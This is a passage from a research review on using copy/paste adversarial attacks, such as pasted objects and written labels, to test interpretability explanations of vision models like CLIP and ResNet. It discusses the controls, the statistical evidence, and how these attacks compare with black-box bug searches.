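| ship → automobile | 7.0 (4.5) | 1.3 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 1.3 (1.9) |
| ship → truck | 5.7 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| horse → automobile | 5.3 (1.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | 2.8 (3.7) | 1.0 (1.4) |

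Most of the images failed to mislead CLIP, but the comparison between methods is more useful than the success rates. The random-neuron and switching-off baselines use the same language model, image generator and filtering, and differ only in the neurons or the descriptions. The results can therefore rank explanations by how well they predict errors, as the researchers suggest. For dogs and for ships mistaken for trucks, the second-order effects are clearly ahead. For birds, their lead over similar words is about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

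The manual filtering is a weakness. A person decided which images counted as showing a dog and no deer, and the paper doesn't say whether that person knew which method had produced each image. It is also unclear whether the removed images still count towards the 100.

Each image contains several suggested objects, so a successful attack doesn't show which of them contributed to the error. Heatmaps indicated that the added objects contributed most to the wrong class, but a heatmap is itself an explanation that may be wrong. Pasting the objects one at a time into photographs of dogs would separate their effects. It would also rule out the possibility that the other words in the prompt made the generator draw the dog unusually. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that a correct description may also fail to produce an error because one neuron's activity can prevent another from activating.

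### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

More recent work often studies the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one concept, unlike the neuron for yachts and cabriolets. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such features as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments.

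In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on the outputs of four CLIP vision transformers, allowing 64 active features per image. They estimated each feature's contribution to a class much as Carter and colleagues did for the activation atlas, but used the image's similarity to the class name instead of the logit. A feature is suspicious if it contributes strongly to a class but doesn't fit the class name, or if its contribution to an image is more than three standard deviations above usual.

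The method found hundreds of unexpected features linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns, text in images and quirks of the dataset. Dreyer and colleagues checked their estimates by deleting features from the representation and measuring how the output changed. This supports the claim that the features affect the predicted class. Pasting an object into the image would also test whether visible content activates the features.

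This first link can be hard to establish in a vision transformer. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that interpreting a feature by looking at the images or patches that activate it most works only if the feature is confined to one place in the image. Attention mixes information from all the patches, so the patch where a feature is active may not contain whatever activated it. Pasting in only the contents of that patch could then have no effect, even though the feature matters. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports that only 10–15% of the features in deeper layers are steerable, meaning that they can be used to control the output.

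For written labels, researchers have mostly tested explanations by disabling the parts of the model that supposedly read text and checking whether the attack stops working. *Dyslexify* (2025) identifies a circuit of attention heads that add information about writing to CLIP's class token, and removes their contribution. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds such heads without labelled examples. These heads respond to scrambled characters much as they do to real words, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.79, which suggests that they detect the appearance of writing rather than its meaning. The evaluation doesn't cover handwriting, so it is unclear whether this defence would work on the apple with its handwritten note.

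### Current multimodal models

Many multimodal models combine an image encoder like CLIP's with a large language model, so they may inherit the encoder's errors. *SCAM* (2025) tests this with 1,162 photographs of objects carrying misleading words. The attacks worked on the leading models of the time, especially those with vulnerable image encoders, but less well on models with larger language models. Digitally added text had much the same effect as handwriting, which supports using digital text in experiments like Goh and colleagues'.

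These photographs test whether writing misleads a model, but their words did not come from an explanation of that particular model. The earlier searches for logos and misleading photographs selected images by their effect on the model's answers, also without using such an explanation. A limited search found no copy/paste test of a 2026 multimodal model that used an explanation of the model's internals to choose what to paste.

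Anyone can submit an edited photograph to a commercial model, but computing second-order effects or training a sparse autoencoder requires the model's weights or activations, which many developers don't publish. With an open model, researchers could choose a suspicious feature in its image encoder, paste the corresponding object into photographs, and record the feature's activation and the model's answer. If the activation rose but the answer stayed correct, the description of the feature could still be right, because the language model might have compensated for the encoder's error.

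## What a successful or failed attack shows about an explanation

The attacks described so far used very different methods, but researchers drew the same inference from them. They used an explanation to predict that a certain object would cause a certain error, and when it did, they counted this as evidence for the explanation.

| Experiment | Model | Source of the explanation | Who chose what to insert | Images | Control | Reported success |
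|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | InceptionV1 | activation atlas | a person | 1,000 per attack | noise patch | about 2 in 5 images |
| Mu and Andreas | ResNet-18 for scenes | formulas for neurons | a person | one per attack, at several sizes and positions | none | single examples |
| Hernandez and colleagues | ResNet-18 | sentences about neurons | a person | three in all | none | all three |
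| Casper and colleagues | ResNet50 | features drawn by a generator | a person | 50 per attack, best six shown | none for pasted objects | single examples |
| SNAFUE | ResNet18 | what the successful photographs share | a program | 50 per pair of classes | unpatched images, target-class patches | 6.9% of patches fooled the network on at least half the images |
| Goh and colleagues | CLIP | inspection of neurons | a person | 1,000 per word | left out images already given the target label | 36% to 95% for three words |
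| Gandelsman and colleagues | CLIP | words for neurons' effects | a program, with filtering by a person | 100 per pair, three runs | random neurons and two other methods | 5% to 23% |
| Pearce and colleagues | small bilinear network | eigenvectors of the weights | computed | handwritten digits | rearranged masks | more errors than the control |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, so the column is not a ranking. SNAFUE's figure counts patches, while most of the others count images. Gandelsman and colleagues gave CLIP only two classes to choose from, so any error had to be the one the attack predicted, whereas InceptionV1 could have given 998 other wrong answers.

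SNAFUE finds the photographs first, and a person then proposes what they have in common. An explanation such as "black and white birds look like killer whales to this network" is therefore untested until someone uses it to predict the effect of new pictures of magpies and penguins. Among the experiments that pasted photographs of objects, only the one by Carter and colleagues combined an explanation stated beforehand, a large number of images and a control for covering part of the picture.

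### Other reasons for a flip

A label can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Each control below is a patch of the same size as the object, in the same place.

| Rival cause | Control that tests for it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| the patch hides part of the original object | random noise | Carter and colleagues |
| any odd insertion upsets the classifier | an unrelated object | nobody in the table, though the random neurons of Gandelsman and colleagues come close |
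| the object really does resemble the target | a picture of the target class | SNAFUE, and Casper and colleagues for generated patches only |
| a hidden motif in that one photograph | several different instances of the named object | Carter and colleagues, with ten patches per attack |

Subtracting the errors that a network makes without any patch, as SNAFUE does, rules out none of these causes.

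A pasted patch can change a network's prediction just by covering part of the image or making the image look unusual. These effects confound the test most when the two classes are similar, because anything that weakens the evidence for a whale then favors a shark. Pasting an unrelated object, such as a shoe, is a stricter control than pasting noise, because the network may react to noise in a way that it doesn't react to objects.

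A patch showing the target class is expected to work, so it serves as a baseline. If another pasted object works much better than a picture of the target, resemblance can't be the whole reason. Pictures of the target hardly worked when Casper and colleagues tried them for randomly chosen classes, which makes the traffic light's success look impressive. However, that success comes from one selected image, and a proper baseline would be to paste a fly into the same 50 photographs of bees. The researchers do take resemblance seriously. They also pasted bees into photographs of traffic lights to get "fly", but they don't call those pictures adversarial, presumably because a bee looks a good deal like a fly.

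The traffic light was meant to rule out a hidden motif, but a single photograph of one has its own background, lighting and edges, any of which could affect the result. If one traffic light works and nine others do nothing, that is evidence against the explanation in terms of coloured circles. Testing the explanation therefore means reporting the results for all ten instead of trying them until one succeeds.

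Even ten baseballs share many features besides their stitching. To test the stitching itself, someone could paint it out and leave the rest of the ball unchanged.

### How much a 40% flip rate is worth

Suppose an object flips 40% of the photographs to the predicted class. How far this supports the explanation depends on how often other objects do the same:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if the explanation is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

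The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. As a first approximation, we assume that the object's flip rate is 40% if the explanation is right, and no higher than that of unrelated control objects if it is wrong. We also assume that the explanation was equally likely to be right or wrong before the test. All the numbers are invented.

| Flip rate of control objects | Likelihood ratio for one flip | Probability that the explanation is right after one flip | Likelihood ratio for 40 flips in 100 photographs |
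|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8 | 0.89 | about 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 0.40 ÷ 0.30 = 1.3 | 0.57 | about 10 |

The last column multiplies the ratios for all 100 photographs, including the 60 that didn't flip. When controls flip 30% of the time, a single flip is almost no evidence, but the 100 photographs together provide moderate evidence.

The figure of 10²⁴ is suspect because it treats the photographs as independent tests of the explanation and assumes that a wrong explanation always leads to an object that behaves like the average control. An object chosen using a wrong explanation may still work for some other reason. Suppose 20 control objects average 5% because one of them flips 43% of the photographs and the other 19 flip 3% each. A person with a completely wrong explanation then has about a one in 20 chance of picking an object that does as well as the real one. The likelihood ratio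 can't exceed 20, and the probability can't exceed 0.95, however many photographs the researchers use. If five of the 20 controls reach 40%, which is compatible with an average of 30%, these limits fall to 4 and 0.80.

Testing one object on more photographs only measures its flip rate more precisely. Getting past the limit requires using the explanation to predict the effects of other objects. If red stitching is what matters, pasting in a red-stitched leather glove should also change the model's label from whale to shark. A second success could multiply the ratio by up to 20 again, provided the glove doesn't share some other relevant feature with the ball. Picking the best of ten objects after seeing the results lowers the limit from 20 to about 2.5.

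None of the table's experiments with pasted photographs reports a flip rate for unrelated objects, so this ratio can't be calculated for the baseball or the igloo.

### When the attack fails

An attack can fail even when the explanation is right, because the prediction also depends on how and where the experimenter pastes the object. Size mattered for both the igloo and the baseball, and position matters too. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* points out that most evaluations of patches assume one fixed place, such as the centre or a corner. If an attack fails with the object in the top left corner, the reason may only be that this corner has little influence on the prediction.

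The rest of the picture can suppress the feature at one size and not at another. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) rendered three-dimensional models of objects in realistic scenes and tested a ResNet-18 on the pictures. The network was generally very good at recognising an orange at twice its normal size, but it failed at that size in one sunlit mountain scene. An experimenter who varied only the size or only the scene could easily have missed this.

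Some photographs are also harder to flip than others. Suppose an object raises the target's logit by 3 in every photograph of the source class without changing the other logits. It flips only the photographs in which the source class led the target by less than 3. If those make up 40% of the photographs, the flip rate is 40%, even though the explanation holds for all of them. A second researcher with clearer photographs might get 10% from the same object and network, and wrongly conclude that the explanation is weak.

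When an attack fails, recording the target class's logit and the activation of any neuron named in the explanation, as well as the predicted label, helps to locate the fault. If the activation doesn't rise, the description of the neuron may be wrong, or the pasted object may be too small or a poor example of the feature. If the activation rises but the logit doesn't, the supposed link between the neuron and the class is doubtful, or something else in the image cancels the effect. If both rise but the label stays the same, the explanation was right about the direction of the effect, but the effect was too small.

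A failed attack is therefore strong evidence against an explanation only if the experimenter also shows that the object activates the neuron strongly, at several sizes and positions, and that the target's logit still doesn't move. Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of their pasted objects, which is more than most experimenters did, but they published no list of formulas that failed to produce a successful attack.

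### What a successful attack leaves open

If the attack works and the controls have no effect, the researchers have shown that the feature can influence the output, but not that the network relies on it in ordinary photographs. The network could recognise nearly all photographs of sharks by the fin and the water, with the detector for teeth and stitching adding a little evidence that rarely changes the classification.

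Testing this requires removing the feature from ordinary pictures as well as adding it to unusual ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both when they cut the source tag out of a horse photograph and added one to a picture of a Ferrari. An equivalent test for the shark would be to cover the mouth in ordinary shark photographs and compare the drop in the logit with the effect of covering an equal area of water.

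A feature can have a large relative effect and still decide very few cases. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, measured this with generated pictures. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate pictures of a class from a plain caption, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", until a classifier has given 20 of them the chosen wrong label.
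2. Have a captioning model describe these pictures.
3. Generate new pictures from the descriptions and see which ones raise the error rate.
4. Cut the caption down to the part that matters, first sentence by sentence and then by dropping adjectives.

A ResNet-50 labelled 0.0014% of the plain flies "bee", and 0.72%, almost 500 times as many, when the caption put the fly on a flower. The flower clearly pushes the network towards "bee", but the network still gave more than 99% of the flies on flowers some other label. The absolute rate depends heavily on the pictures. With another image generator, DALL·E 2, the same network labelled nine of 30 flies on flowers "bee", and none of 30 plain flies. With photographs from Google Images, the counts were two of 30 and none of 30.

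A correct explanation may also be far from complete. For Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards, the automated search settled on a green background, which raised the error rate from 0.00022% to 0.0032%. The researchers then tried cats walking in snow, a stronger cause that the search had missed, and got an error rate of 0.016%, five times the rate for green backgrounds. Copy/paste attacks can also miss stronger causes, because each one tests only the object that somebody thought of. Explanations of single neurons can't capture a concept that the network spreads over several neurons, as Mu and Andreas acknowledge.

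### Is being able to exploit a network the right standard?

Casper and colleagues argue that coming up with an interpretation is easy, but showing that it provides useful understanding is much harder. By their standard, a person should understand a mistake "well enough to manually exploit it". This guards against explanations that merely look convincing, and it requires a prediction about new combinations of natural features, where a test set is of little help. Casper and colleagues concede that their evaluation is only a proof of concept.

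However, people can exploit a network without interpreting it. Trial and error would be enough for a real example that Casper and colleagues mention, in which people inserted smaller images into pornographic pictures to get them past automatic filters.

Leclerc et al. and Wiles et al. make the objection much stronger, because they search systematically and find errors that a person can describe. Both treat the classifier as a black box, using its outputs but not its weights or activations. In one *3DB* experiment, the network had more trouble recognising a coffee mug when the inside was visible. Mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the network relies partly on the contents. They filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The predicted label stayed the same for all the liquids in only 20.7% of the views, and "coffee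 mug" was most likely when the mug contained coffee. One researcher went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

This is very close to a copy/paste test, and in one respect it is better than most, since only the liquid changes. However, the network recognised the mug model only 13.4% of the time in simple poses on a white background, so its labels may have been easy to shift. Casper and colleagues evidently see the similarity, because their comparison of methods lists *3DB* as useful for copy/paste attacks.

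The objection weakens the claim that a successful exploit demonstrates the value of looking inside a network, but it does much less harm to the test itself. If adding red stitching changes the network's label from whale to shark and proper controls don't, the result supports the explanation that predicted it, even if someone else could have found the baseball by trying thousands of objects. The explanation "flies on flowers look like bees to this network" passes the same test, so a successful exploit doesn't show whether an explanation came from the network's internals or from watching its behaviour.

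The best reply in defense of interpretability is that people have to choose where black-box methods search. A *3DB* user must specify the objects, scenes and changes beforehand, and the search included the liquid in the mug only because the researchers had already thought of it. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* makes this criticism of searches over a fixed set of changes. Wiles and colleagues use a more open-ended method, but they admit that it can't prove the absence of errors and that their generator may almost never produce unusual scenes. Their example is a lawnmower falling from the sky, which appears in an ImageNet training photograph. The generator is hardly more likely to produce a whale beside a baseball.

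Rare errors also take a lot of computation to find by looking only at a network's outputs. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats to collect 20 that the network called snow leopards. For each pair of classes, SNAFUE needs about 76,000 runs of the network once it has the candidates' embeddings, mostly because training each synthetic patch takes 2,048 insertions. Although the comparison favors SNAFUE, since a pasted object causes errors far more often than an ordinary background does, the difference is more than a hundredfold.

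Defenders of black-box search can answer that those errors are hard to find because they rarely happen, and that engineers should worry first about more common ones. The errors that black-box search finds also tend to recur in real scenes. Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt rendered scenes in a real room, half of them with errors and half without, and the network's success or failure on the photographs matched the renderings 85% of the time. No study in the table ran a comparable test with pasted objects. SNAFUE's speed comes from gradients and activations, which a program can use without anybody understanding them, so that speed is an argument for access to the network's internals but not yet for interpretation.

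*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* partly accepts the objection. It acknowledges that interpretability tools have revealed comparatively few previously unknown bugs, and that someone who already has a dataset may do as well by looking at how the network handles it.

Comparing methods on an equal budget would settle the matter. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark built on models with known behaviour, compares each method that looks inside a model with a black-box method given the same budget and the same record of questions and answers. When the model truthfully explains its own behaviour, prompting it works at least as well as any method that looks inside. Access to the internals helps only when a method isolates the features that matter to the decision. An ordinary image classifier can't explain itself, so the result for truthful models doesn't carry over directly, but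 tests of vision model interpretations should still compare methods on an equal budget.

For SNAFUE, 76,000 runs would be enough to test about 1,500 random photographs, each pasted into all 50 images of the source class, and counting the extra computation for gradients would allow even more. If the best ten of those photographs fooled the network as often as SNAFUE's ten, the search through the network's internals would have added nothing. There is some reason to expect it to add something, since optimizing images against the model also helped the search in *DASH*.

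Helping someone attack a model is also only part of what people want from an explanation. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability should help to fix the root causes of unwanted behaviour, detect faulty mechanisms and predict problems before they arise, and that its claims must therefore be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A copy/paste attack with a stated target tests a prediction and can fail, so the claim behind it is falsifiable, but six selected pictures provide little evidence that the result is reproducible.

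An explanation of a network's internals can also yield predictions that a black-box search can't. If the igloo works through the neuron that Mu and Andreas describe, switching that neuron off should weaken the attack, lowering the "clean room" logit by an amount given by the output weight. Switching off other neurons that matter as much to "clean room" on ordinary photographs should weaken the attack less. If switching off any of these neurons had the same effect, the explanation would lose most of its support, even though the igloo would still fool the intact network.
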